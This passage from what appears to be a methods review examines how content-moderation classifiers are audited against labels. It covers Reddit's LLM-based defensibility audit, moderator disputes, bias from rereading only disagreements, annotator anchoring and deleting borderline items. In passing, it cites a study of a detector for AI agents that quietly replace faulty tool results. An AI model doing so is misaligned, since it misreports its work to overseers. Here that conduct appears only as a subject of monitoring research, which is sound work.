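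The same dispute arises over quoted abuse. Suppose the guidelines forbid slurs but don't mention quotation, and a user quotes a slur while reporting the person who used it. An auditor who follows the wording will say the post breaks the rule, while one who follows the rule's purpose will probably say it doesn't. If the annotators labelled the post harmless and the classifier flagged it, the first auditor will record an annotator fault and the second a model fault. Somebody has to decide before the audit starts how far auditors may look beyond the wording.

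David Turner turned Hart's example into an online game called No Vehicles in the Park, which asks players to apply the rule to a short series of cases. Luu uses the game in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* to argue that large platforms cannot write moderation policies everyone agrees on, since people disagree even about this simple rule.

Platforms differ in whether they want their rules to leave cases open. According to *CoPE* (2025), which describes a language model for labelling content, companies generally want policies for frontline reviewers to be black and white, so that reviewers use as little personal judgement as possible. Reddit, however, deliberately keeps its rules flexible so that moderators can apply them to situations nobody expected.

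### An audit of decisions on Reddit

If the rules allow a comment to be either kept or removed, a classifier scored against moderators' decisions is marked wrong whenever it makes a different choice from the moderator. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) propose checking the classifier's decisions against the written rules instead. Both work at Reddit, and they tested the method on more than 193,000 decisions made offline, none of which affected users.

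The audit has four steps.

1. The classifier proposes to remove or approve a piece of content.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, receives the content, the proposed decision, Reddit's site-wide rules, the community's own rules and its precedents. It sets out its reasoning and cites a rule.
3. The language model answers yes or no to the "inverse check", which asks whether the opposite decision could also be justified.
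4. It grades the proposed decision on three levels.

The language model acts as an auditor and does not choose between removal and approval. Its grades correspond roughly to the three kinds of disagreement in an error audit.

| Grade | Meaning | Likely kind of disagreement if the moderator decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly defensible | A rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision | Annotator fault |
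| Plausibly defensible | The rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support the decision | Borderline case |
| Indefensible | No rule authorises the decision, or the reasoning misapplies a rule or invents one | Model fault |

O'Herlihy and Català summarise the results in two numbers:

Defensibility Index = robustly or plausibly defensible decisions / all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite could also be justified / all decisions

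If the auditor grades 70 of 100 decisions robustly defensible, 20 plausibly defensible and 10 indefensible, the Defensibility Index is 90%. If the auditor answers "yes" to the inverse check for 15 of the 100, the Ambiguity Index is 15%. O'Herlihy and Català want the Defensibility Index to be at least 90% and the Ambiguity Index at most 15%.

They define a decision as defensible if it follows logically from the content, the rules and the precedents, with no added premises. They also cite Hart's later work for the idea of a penumbra, which is hard to reconcile with that definition. To remove "Only an idiot would believe that", a moderator needs the premise that insulting everyone who holds a belief counts as insulting the user who has just stated it. The forum's rule does not supply that premise. Unless a precedent does, neither removing the comment nor keeping it follows by logic alone, and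 the auditor has to judge whether a reading of the rule is reasonable. A human auditor would have to do the same, but the results then depend on the auditor's judgement as well as on the rules.

### What the audit found

O'Herlihy and Català used two main samples. The random sample has 26,902 decisions from 398 communities and is meant to resemble Reddit's ordinary traffic. The balanced sample has 19,899 decisions, with more contested cases than usual.

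| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| False negatives judged defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The auditor judged that about 80% of the false negatives (approvals of content that a moderator had removed) were defensible. If the auditor is right, the written rules allow most of the classifier's apparent misses.

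The classifier and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 decisions in the balanced sample. The auditor judged the classifier's decision indefensible in 1,311 of them (19.4%), which the paper counts as model errors, and defensible in the other 5,449 (80.6%). The paper gives the same percentage for all disagreements as for false negatives, but doesn't report how many of the 6,760 were false positives.

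O'Herlihy and Català explain that the 5,449 cases include two situations. In some, the written rules allow either decision. In others, the classifier followed the written rules and the moderator enforced an unwritten norm. They don't count the two separately, so the 80.6% is not a share of borderline cases. The difference matters to whoever has to act on the audit. If moderators keep removing jokes that the rules clearly allow, the rules are not ambiguous, and the community has to write the norm down or stop enforcing it.

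The paper does not break down the disagreements by grade, which would have helped explain them. A moderator's rejection of a robustly defensible decision suggests an unwritten norm or a mistake by the moderator, while rejection of a plausibly defensible one suggests ambiguity. For comparison, Vidgen and colleagues classed at most 46% of their disagreements as edge cases.

### F1 and the Defensibility Index

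O'Herlihy and Català call the gap between F1 and the Defensibility Index their central result. It is 33 points in the balanced sample and 46.6 in the random sample. But the two scores would differ even if every rule were clear, because F1 excludes content that the classifier and the moderator both approved, while the Defensibility Index includes it.

Accuracy is a better comparison because it also covers every decision. In the balanced sample, the classifier agreed with the moderator on 13,139 of 19,899 decisions, or 66.0%. The gap between accuracy and the Defensibility Index is therefore about 21 points.

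The paper doesn't report accuracy for the random sample, where the difference could be much larger. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 decisions, including 210 correct removals and 500 errors. Its F1 is about 46%, almost the same as in the random sample, but its accuracy is 95%, which is higher than the random sample's Defensibility Index of 92.3%. With these numbers, the gap would therefore disappear.

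Counting the 5,449 defensible disagreements as correct adds 27 points to accuracy. The auditor also rejected about 1,200 decisions on which the classifier and the moderator had agreed, which lowers accuracy by about six points and leaves a net gain of 21. These decisions are worth rereading, since either the classifier and the moderator made the same mistake or the auditor was wrong.

### The same decisions under fuller rules

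The best experiment in the paper uses 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community where users answer each other's questions. Its moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade and publish them in three versions. The shortest lists only the rules' titles, such as "No questions seeking professional advice". The sidebar version adds brief descriptions and examples, and the wiki has the full text with exceptions and worked examples. The auditor graded the same decisions under each version.

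| Rules given to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Sidebar | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Wiki | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

The auditor judged the opposite decision justifiable in about 4,000 fewer cases with the full text of the guidelines than with the titles alone. The content, the decisions and the auditor were the same, so the fuller text must have caused nearly all of this fall. Much of the apparent ambiguity came from leaving out details that the moderators had already written down. Anyone auditing labels should work from the full guidelines rather than a summary.

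Most of the improvement came from the short descriptions, and most of it was in removals. For removals, the Ambiguity Index fell from 32.0% with the titles to 10.2% with either longer version. O'Herlihy and Català explain that a removal needs a rule that authorises it, whereas an approval only needs the absence of a violation.

The result comes from one community with unusually mature rules, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Nobody checked whether r/AskReddit's moderators agreed that the fuller text settled these cases. A language model with more text to quote may give more confident answers without being more accurate.

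Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to Bluesky's short label definitions roughly halved how often models flagged randomly chosen posts and improved F1 by up to 25%. The models had been flagging far more posts than human annotators did, so the rules brought them closer to the annotators' decisions. However, only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so a few posts can change these F1 scores noticeably.

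### How much does it take to be defensible?

The Defensibility Index hardly changed in the r/AskReddit experiment. Even when the auditor had only the titles, it judged 97.4% of decisions defensible. The classifier's decisions may have been very good, but the high figure also suggests that the standard is easy to meet. A short title leaves much open to interpretation, and the auditor accepts a decision if an ambiguous rule could reasonably support it.

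The low bar matters most for false negatives. Every false negative is an approval, and an approval is defensible whenever no rule clearly forbids the content. The auditor would therefore probably accept many approvals from a program that approved everything. The paper doesn't report how such a program would score, so it is hard to tell how impressive 80% is.

The Ambiguity Index has a different fault in that it counts some plain errors as ambiguity. In repeated audits of the random sample, the auditor answered "yes" to the inverse check for 86% to 90% of the decisions it had judged indefensible. O'Herlihy and Català interpret this as one strong rule supporting both actions. A simpler explanation is that if approving a comment is indefensible, removing it is usually right. The opposite decision is then justified because the classifier made a mistake, even though the rule may be clear.

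In those repeated audits, the Ambiguity Index was about 22%, of which indefensible decisions contributed six or seven points. The r/AskReddit result largely holds despite this objection. Indefensible decisions can account for at most 2.6 of the 18.2 points under the titles and 1.9 of the 7.4 under the wiki, so most of the fall must come from defensible decisions.

The paper also reports 18.3% for the random sample in the main results but between 22.2% and 22.8% in the repeated audits. The repeated audits used different settings for the randomness of the language model's output, but that probably does not explain the difference, because the settings just above and just below the original one both gave about 22%.

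### Is the auditor too lenient?

The Defensibility Index depends on a language model's judgement, so a lenient auditor would raise it. O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge the risk of circularity and offer four replies.

They argue that an auditor that simply preferred the classifier's decisions would produce a low index, whereas they found a high one. But such an auditor would approve those decisions and produce a high index, so their result is what favouritism would predict.

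The classifier and the auditor may have been the same model. An appendix describes a test on the balanced sample in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both classifier and auditor, and it reports the same values as the main text. O'Herlihy and Català themselves warn that an auditor built on the same model as a classifier may favour the classifier's decisions.

Their second reply is a survey in which 121 people rated how defensible the decisions were in 30 cases. People's ratings correlated with the auditor's at 0.66. Almost everyone rated every case, so the average ratings are fairly reliable, but the correlation is uncertain because there were only 30 cases (the 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.8).

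More importantly, a correlation measures whether people and the auditor rank cases similarly, not whether they use the same threshold for calling a decision defensible. If the auditor graded every decision one step more generously than people did, the correlation could still be perfect. The survey therefore supports using the audit to decide which cases to review first, but offers little support for the claim that 80% of false negatives are defensible.

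The third reply, the r/AskReddit experiment, is good evidence that the auditor used the rules. If it had ignored them and followed its own preferences, changing the rule text would have made no difference. But the experiment does not rule out leniency, because a lenient auditor can also read the rules and become more certain when they contain more detail.

Finally, they show that a measure of the auditor's certainty varies more in the cases it labels ambiguous. They calculate this measure from the probabilities that the language model assigns to possible words in its answer. Both results come from the same auditor, so they show that it is consistent with itself but are not an independent check.

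The verdict on a single case can also change from run to run. O'Herlihy and Català audited each of 100 contested cases 1,000 times, with very little randomness in the output. In 44 cases, the auditor judged the decision indefensible in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of the runs. Thirteen of the 44 were among 50 cases that the researchers had chosen because they seemed stable. The Defensibility Index for all 100 cases stayed between 71% and 73% when the researchers increased the randomness, so an average over many decisions is more dependable than the verdict on one comment.

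The basic objection to scoring by agreement still holds, but the size of the problem is still unknown. To measure it, people who know the communities' rules could grade a few hundred randomly chosen disagreements without seeing the auditor's grades. They would need to use the same three levels as the auditor, so that the researchers could see whether the auditor accepts decisions that people reject.

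### A proposed limit on automation

O'Herlihy and Català also propose a "Governance Gate" based on the two indices. Reddit would automate decisions only in communities with at least 25 audited decisions, a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%. Human moderators would review the rest. Reddit had not deployed the gate when they wrote the paper.

Using both indices helps because a classifier can do well in a community whose rules are still too open for automation. Of 270 communities with enough audited decisions, 65 had a high average Defensibility Index (92.2%) but also a high Ambiguity Index (23.0%). Retraining the classifier would do little to help these communities. They might want clearer rules or be happy to leave the decisions to people.

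About 77% of the 270 communities would pass the gate, and they account for 78.6% of the decisions. Among the automated decisions, the share judged indefensible would fall from 5.66% to 2.72%. The paper's figure for this reduction in risk is 64.9%, but a fall from 5.66% to 2.72% is a reduction of 52%.

The higher figure may come from counting the classifier's indefensible decisions per 100 decisions overall, including those sent to human moderators. Automating all 100 would produce 5.66 indefensible decisions. With the gate, the classifier would make only 78.6 of the 100, and 2.72% of those is 2.14, a reduction of 62%. The published reductions for three versions of the gate all fit this calculation if the starting rate is about 6.1% instead of 5.66%. Measured this way, part of the reduction comes from automating fewer decisions. Sending a random fifth of all decisions to moderators would cut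 the classifier's count by a fifth, even if the moderators made indefensible decisions at the same rate as the classifier.

The minimum of 25 decisions is also low. A community whose true rate of indefensible decisions is 15% should fail the gate. But a random sample of 25 has about a one in four chance of containing two or fewer indefensible decisions, which is few enough to meet the Defensibility Index threshold.

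The Ambiguity Index mostly determines which communities pass. In the paper's tests, raising the required Defensibility Index from 85% to 90% excluded no further communities. The Ambiguity Index therefore matters most for automation, but it counts some errors as ambiguity and has two different values for the random sample.

### Disputes among Reddit moderators

Moderators sometimes overrule one another, and these disagreements, like the rules themselves, are evidence about open cases. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities. It counted a case as disputed if at least one moderator had approved the content and another had removed it. Some of the moderators were bots, including AutoModerator, a program that removes comments containing listed words.

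Disputed cases accounted for 578,251 of 4,272,178 actions, or 13.5%. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one case in seven, but it is a share of actions. Each disputed comment involves at least two actions, so if the count is right, at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or one in 13, were disputed.

Many of these disputes arise even though the rules settle the case. In disputed cases where a bot acted first, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and a person usually then restored it. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". No sensible reading of a rule supports that removal, so it is a model fault.

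It is unclear how many disputes were between people. The paper reports that 54% of disputed cases involved only human moderators, but that a human took both the first and last actions in only 8% of disputed cases. The two figures cannot both be right for the same set of cases, because in a case without bots a human must take the first and last actions. Disputes between people could make up about 7% of all moderation actions or only about 1%.

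Alipour and colleagues compared the reasons recorded in the logs for disputed and undisputed cases. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and about 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (a group from one community entering another to disrupt it) were also more common among disputed cases. Format problems, such as comments that were too short, were more common among undisputed ones.

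The trolling and brigading cases suggest that missing facts cause many disputes. A community can clearly ban both, but a moderator still has to work out whether someone is being provocative on purpose, or where a group of users came from. A single comment often doesn't reveal either. This evidence is incomplete because only about 16% of the comments had a usable reason in the log, and some of the disputes began with a crude word filter.

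When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. That may be true, but longer service could also give moderators more authority or confidence to overrule a colleague, even when the rules allow both decisions.

A dispute in the log can come from an open rule, a missing fact or a careless mistake, and the absence of a dispute is not good evidence that the rule is clear. The logs contain only about 1.15 actions per comment, so most comments received a single action. Another moderator may have disagreed and left the decision alone, or may never have seen the comment. The communities had also chosen to publish their logs, and many discuss politics or other controversial subjects, so disputes may be more or less common elsewhere on Reddit.

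Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in each case as the reference label and tested six language models against it, giving them the community's description and rules. The best model, Llama 70B, scored a macro-F1 of 0.61 on undisputed cases that only humans had handled. It scored 0.51 on disputes between humans, about what random guessing would achieve on these balanced samples. Newer models might do better, but their scores on these disputes would still be hard to interpret, because at least one moderator has given the same answer as the model, whichever answer it gives.

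## How can an audit mislead the people who run it?

In most hand audits, reviewers reread only the items on which the classifier and the reference label disagree. This saves a lot of reading, but it can make the classifier look better than it is, even when the reviewers judge every item correctly. Reviewers may also lean towards an answer they have already seen. An audit that drops borderline items leaves out the decisions that are hardest for a platform.

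### Rereading only the disagreements

Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 comments in a test set of 10,000 as harmful. A classifier flags 750 of these, misses the other 250 and also flags 250 comments labelled harmless, so its precision and recall are both 0.75. Reviewers reread the 500 disagreements and find that 130 of the false positives are harmful and 60 of the false negatives are harmless. Correcting those labels raises precision to 0.88 and recall to 0.82.

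The reviewers have not looked at the 9,500 comments where the classifier and the label agree. Suppose 30 of the true positives are in fact harmless and 88 of the true negatives are harmful.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 750 | 250 | 250 | 8,750 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrong labels corrected among disagreements only | 880 | 120 | 190 | 8,810 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
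| All wrong labels corrected | 850 | 150 | 278 | 8,722 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Correcting these 118 labels as well removes the gain in recall. If the true negatives had contained 100 harmful comments instead of 88, recall would have been lower than before the audit. The 88 comments are only 1% of the true negatives, but they are 8% of all harmful comments.

A selective review rereads only the cases where the classifier and the annotators disagree, so every label it corrects turns an apparent error into a correct answer. Rereading the agreements could only turn apparent correct answers into errors. Scores after a selective review are therefore upper limits, including the 85.9% accuracy that Vidgen and colleagues' classifier reaches once the annotator errors are corrected.

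Medical researchers have used the same shortcut, called "discrepant resolution". The FDA, which regulates diagnostic tests in the United States, advises against it and gives an example with 220 people. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them. A definitive test of the other nine shows that the new test is right about eight, which raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211, including six people whose disease they missed. After the revision, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 people with the disease (98%), but it actually detects 44 of 51 (86%).

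The FDA adds that even a coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. If the reviewers had flipped a coin for each of the 500 disagreements, they would on average have overturned 125 false positives and 125 false negatives. Precision and recall would both have risen to about 0.88, slightly better than the careful review achieved.

A classifier is especially likely to share the errors in the labels when it has learned from the same annotators. If annotators mistook harmless tweets in African American English for abuse and the classifier now does the same, each of those tweets counts as a true positive. A coded insult that both the annotators and the classifier miss counts as a true negative. A selective review can therefore find the annotators' occasional slips but miss their most consistent mistakes.

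Shared errors have turned up in other fields. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if a particular object appears in an image, and the models' true positives fell significantly. Some of that fall may be because the researchers also removed ambiguous questions.

### Sampling the agreements

The remedy is to reread a random sample of the agreements too and scale up the result. If reviewers find *h* harmful comments in a random sample of *n* true negatives, and there are *N* true negatives altogether, then

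estimated recall = TP / (TP + FN + *N* × *h* / *n*)

where TP and FN are the counts after the other corrections. In the example, *N* is 8,750, and if the reviewers have reread all the true positives, TP is 850 and FN is 190. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the sample.

| True negatives reread | Harmful comments found, in 95% of samples | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 to 5 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
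| 1,000 | 5 to 16 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| 3,000 | 22 to 39 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

About one in eight samples of 200 true negatives would contain no harmful comments, and the reviewers might conclude that recall really was 0.82. Precision is much easier to estimate than recall. Rereading 200 of the 750 true positives would usually put precision between 0.83 and 0.87. But each comment in a sample of 200 true negatives represents about 44, so finding one more harmful comment lowers estimated recall by about three points.

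A sample with no errors can also be too small to rule out a substantial error rate. When reviewers find no errors in *n* items, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* (the 95% upper limit). *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), which studies AI code review, reports a recheck of 40 items with no disagreements and notes that the limit is still about 7%. In the example, 7% of the true negatives would be about 600 harmful comments, enough to lower recall to about 0.5.

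Lu and colleagues included a check of this kind when they built RuleSafe-VL. Two language models judged every case twice, and experts audited a random 300 of the cases where all four judgements agreed. Even if the experts found no errors in those 300, the true error rate could still be 1%, the rate that cancelled the gain in recall above.

Auditors can save effort by sampling more heavily where they expect mistakes, such as among comments that the classifier almost flagged or that one annotator called harmful. They then have to weight each group by its size. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) does this for a detector of AI agents that quietly replace a faulty tool result with the right value. Annotators judged 30 of the 1,020 events that the detector had flagged and 30 of the 2,148 that it had not, so each flagged event they judged counted as 34 and each unflagged one as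 about 72.

### Corrections that favour one classifier

Selective review also distorts comparisons between classifiers. Suppose classifiers A and B each start with the counts in the top row of the first table but never make an apparent error on the same comment. For each classifier, 130 of the apparent false positives are really harmful, and 60 of the apparent false negatives are really harmless.

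| Disagreements reviewed | A: precision, recall | B: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| A's only | 0.88, 0.82 | 0.69, 0.64 |
| A's and B's | 0.82, 0.72 | 0.82, 0.72 |

The two classifiers are equally good, but reviewing only the labels that A disagreed with makes A look far better. B had agreed with the 190 wrong labels that the reviewers corrected, so those answers now count as errors. The wrong labels that B had disagreed with still count against it, because nobody has reviewed them.

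A company that audits its own model and then publishes the corrected test set can produce this result unintentionally. The FDA warns of the same problem in medicine, where a standard that includes a new test's own results will probably favour that test. To compare classifiers fairly, auditors should review the items on which any of the classifiers disagrees with the label, plus a sample of the items on which they all agree with it.

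*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for classifying speakers from their words, acknowledges a related circularity. Its makers chose many items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels, had people relabel them and later scored Claude on the result. They hid Claude's outputs from the main annotators, which helps keep its answers out of the labels, and they also tested several other models. But Claude's disagreements still determined much of what the benchmark contains. This could raise or lower Claude's score, depending on how often the original labels on those items were wrong.

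### Seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who knows the classifier's answer may accept it too readily. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly a model's suggestions influence annotators. Crowd workers chose themes for 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19. Five workers labelled each excerpt without help, and other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

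GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the majority labels of unaided workers and 0.79 when scored against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. When the researchers repeated this with Llama 3.1, its F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect. Unaided majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's labels, while majorities that had seen the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the researchers presented them.

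Agreement also rose, with all five workers choosing the same GPT-4 label in only 8% of cases when unaided, but in 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. High agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct if they have all seen the same answer.

The suggestions might have improved the labels, and such a subjective task has no answer key to check them against. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) reports an older experiment on grammar that gives some reason to doubt that they did. Judges compared reference labels that people had produced themselves with others based on the output of a parser, a program that analyses sentences. Where the two differed, the judges tended to prefer the human-made labels, though this preference was not clear where two parsers had given the same analysis.

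The strength of the effect varies. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared annotators who saw a proposed name for an object in a picture with annotators who did not. The proposal clearly influenced annotators in some image collections and had little or no effect in another. The paper attributes this to how ambiguous the images were and how easily annotators could tell the classes apart. If the same is true of comments, knowing the classifier's answer would influence annotators little on "You are an idiot" and much more on "Only an idiot would believe that".

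None of these experiments involved harmful content or an error audit, so the size of the effect in such audits is unknown. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers do. But hiding the classifier's answer takes very little effort.

The auditor has to hide the reference label as well. Reviewers who see the label and know they are reading only disagreements can work out what the classifier answered. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts relabelled texts in random order without seeing the original label or the model's prediction. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues report that blind relabelling of 84 disagreements between an automated evaluator and human labellers changed 18 labels.

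Mixing in items on which the classifier and the annotator agreed makes blinding more effective, because reviewers can no longer assume that one of them got each item wrong. The audit needs a sample of these agreements anyway.

Reviewers need to see both answers to explain why the annotator and the classifier differed, but they can record a blind verdict first. Some will then change their minds for good reasons, for example because the classifier caught an insult they had overlooked at the end of a long comment. The auditor should keep both the blind and final verdicts to show how often reviewers moved towards the classifier.

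### Relying on one reviewer

A blind reviewer still makes mistakes, and these matter most among the true negatives. If a reviewer wrongly labels 1% of harmless comments as harmful, rereading all 8,750 true negatives in the example would produce about 87 false discoveries on top of the 88 real ones, and estimated recall would be 0.70 instead of 0.75. A second reviewer who independently checked those 175 comments would remove nearly all the false discoveries.

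Two careful people can also apply a definition differently. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, two annotators judged whether an agent had quietly replaced a result, and they agreed on only 24 of 42 events (kappa = 0.17). One annotator counted ten replacements that the detector had missed. In eight of these, the agent had repeated the same tool call, which the definition excludes, and the other annotator rejected all eight. When those eight are left out, the detector's recall estimated from the first annotator's labels is 83%. Because each unflagged event in the sample represented about 72 events, an audit that relied on the first annotator alone could have made the detector look much worse.

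Reviewers who discuss a text can catch what one of them missed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, two experts worked separately and then discussed the texts they disagreed on. In 69% of the labels they changed, they switched to saying that the text contained a contradiction, which suggests that one of them had missed it at first.

A language model is a poor substitute for a second human reviewer, because two models can make the same mistakes. *We Fixed the Scorer First* used a model to recheck 40 items, and for this reason describes the result as a second model's agreement rather than verification.

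### Deleting borderline items

Some dataset makers remove items that their reviewers cannot settle. For RuleSafe-VL, Lu and colleagues sent 1,161 cases to experts because four language-model judgements of each case were not unanimous. They removed any case that was still ambiguous after expert review. In all, they removed 86 cases and kept 2,166. One of their grounds for removal was "unresolved policy ambiguity", meaning that the policy allows incompatible interpretations.

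A good argument for this rule is that it is unfair to mark an answer wrong when no answer is right. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tried three ways of training a classifier on the HateXplain dataset, and none recovered accuracy on posts near the line between hateful and offensive. The paper concludes that the labels for those posts were never reliable.

Deleting cases changes what a benchmark tests. Lu and colleagues kept their underdetermined cases, so RuleSafe-VL can test whether a model detects that a fact is missing. But the experts removed the cases in which they could not resolve the policy's ambiguity, so the benchmark cannot test whether a model detects that the policy itself is unclear. Removing these 86 cases changes overall accuracy by at most about four points, because they are less than 4% of the total.

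Other datasets leave out far more. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention an earlier collection of Algerian YouTube comments that includes only those on which all three annotators agreed. Leaving out disputed comments probably raises scores a lot. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) cites results for a dataset of 10,753 tweets, each labelled by five people as offensive or not. F1 was about 0.91 on tweets with a unanimous label and 0.62 on those that split the annotators three to two.

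Deleting comments with split votes also removes evidence of wrong labels, because annotators can disagree about a comment that isn't borderline. Suppose two of three annotators label a derogatory generalisation about women "not sexist" and the third labels it "sexist". The third vote is a sign that the majority label may be wrong, but a dataset limited to unanimous comments would exclude the comment. If all three annotators had wrongly chosen "not sexist", the comment would stay in and its label would look more reliable.

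The FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test appear to perform better than it does in practice. When a test result is unclear, the agency suggests reporting the scores twice, once with the unclear results counted as positive and once as negative. Auditors can do the same with borderline labels.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 comments in the fully corrected example are borderline. The classifier flagged 100 of them, and the reviewers would call 40 of those harmful if they had to choose. It passed the other 100, and they would call 70 of those harmful.

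| Treatment of the 200 borderline comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' best guess | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| All counted as harmful | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All counted as harmless | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Deleted | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Either answer accepted | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Precision changes by ten points depending on how the developer treats 2% of the comments. A developer who is allowed to decide this after seeing the scores can choose the treatment that makes the classifier look better.

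The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much the choice can matter. Qwen3Guard is a safety classifier that labels messages to and from chatbots "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Strict mode counts controversial messages as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version has an F1 of 68.9 (out of 100) in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another benchmark, Aegis, strict mode does better, with 91.4 compared to 76.0 in loose mode.

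The report gives an average F1 of 90.0 across seven English benchmarks of user prompts and notes that this uses the better mode for each benchmark. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. Choosing a mode for each benchmark is defensible because the benchmarks follow different policies. A platform would also choose the mode that suits its own policy, but it would have to do so before knowing the results.

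A benchmark can avoid this problem by fixing the treatments in advance. *FlexGuard* (2026) introduces FlexBench, which assigns each item one of five severity levels and scores every classifier under three policies. The strict policy accepts only benign content, the moderate one also accepts low-severity content, and the loose one accepts everything up to moderate severity. Half the items are benign and the other four levels are equally common, so the share of unsafe items falls from 50% to 37.5% to 25% as the policy loosens. This change alone affects F1, so it is safer to compare classifiers under one policy than to compare one classifier's scores across policies.

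However, some cases are borderline for reasons other than severity. "Only an idiot would believe that" is a mild insult on any reading, but the forum's moderators disagree about who it is aimed at.

### What an audit should report

Readers can judge an audit only if they know which items the reviewers read and what information the reviewers could see. The FDA asks for the original table of results, a full account of omitted cases, and counts and confidence intervals alongside percentages. A useful audit report for a harmful-content classifier would cover the following.

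1. The original confusion matrix and the version of the guidelines that the reviewers applied.
2. The sampling, with the number of items drawn from each of the four cells and the method of selection. In the running example, this might be all 500 disagreements, all 750 true positives and a random 3,000 of the 8,750 true negatives. The auditor should also list any items left out and say why.
3. The share of harmful content in the test set and on the platform. In the fully corrected example, 11% of comments are harmful and precision is 0.85. If only 1% were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 0.31.
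4. The blinding. The report should say whether reviewers saw the label, the classifier's answer or both, whether they knew which items were disagreements, and whether they had helped to build the classifier or the dataset.
5. The reviewers' agreement before any discussion, calculated separately for agreements and disagreements between classifier and label. Pooling the two would let thousands of easy true negatives hide frequent disputes over the rest.
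6. The scores with borderline items counted as harmful, counted as harmless and left out, each with a margin of error. The auditor should choose the main score before seeing any of them.

An auditor who can reread only the disagreements can still publish a useful list of wrong labels and report whether the classifier or the annotators were right more often. The FDA considers that comparison legitimate if the test used to settle the disagreements is reliable enough, but it knows of no valid way to turn the comparison into corrected accuracy figures. The score against the original labels should therefore remain the main result, with the corrections listed beside it.

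## Can statistical tools and language models find the wrong labels?

One reviewer would need more than 80 hours to reread a test set of 10,000 comments at half a minute each. Auditors can shorten the job with tools that rank labels by how likely they are to be wrong. Some tools compare each label with the predictions of a classifier trained on the same dataset, and others use a language model that was never given the labels. People who reread the labels flagged by either kind of tool have often found that half or more were acceptable.

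### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a five-step method that needs only the labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities.

1. Split the dataset into parts, usually four. Train a classifier on three of them, have it predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every comment has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
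2. Set a threshold for each label. This is the average probability that the classifier gives the label among comments that carry it.
3. Give each comment a likely label, the one whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches both thresholds, the more probable label counts. If it reaches neither, the comment has no likely label.
4. Count the comments in a table of given labels against likely labels, and use the table to estimate how many labels are wrong.
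5. Rank the comments, starting with those whose given label looks least plausible.

The held-out predictions in step 1 matter because a classifier can memorise its training data. If it has memorised a comment as "harmless", it will tend to repeat that label even when the label is wrong. *Confident learning* therefore fails on ordinary training predictions, which are overconfident, as *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) points out.

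The table applies the method to five invented comments from the forum that bans "insults directed at another user".

| Comment | Given label | Probability of "harmful" | Probability of "harmless" | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | harmful | 0.90 | 0.10 | harmful |
| "He called me an idiot" | harmful | 0.20 | 0.80 | harmless |
| "Only an idiot would believe that" | harmful | 0.46 | 0.54 | none |
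| "Read the rules, clown" | harmless | 0.65 | 0.35 | harmful |
| "Thanks, that helped" | harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 | harmless |

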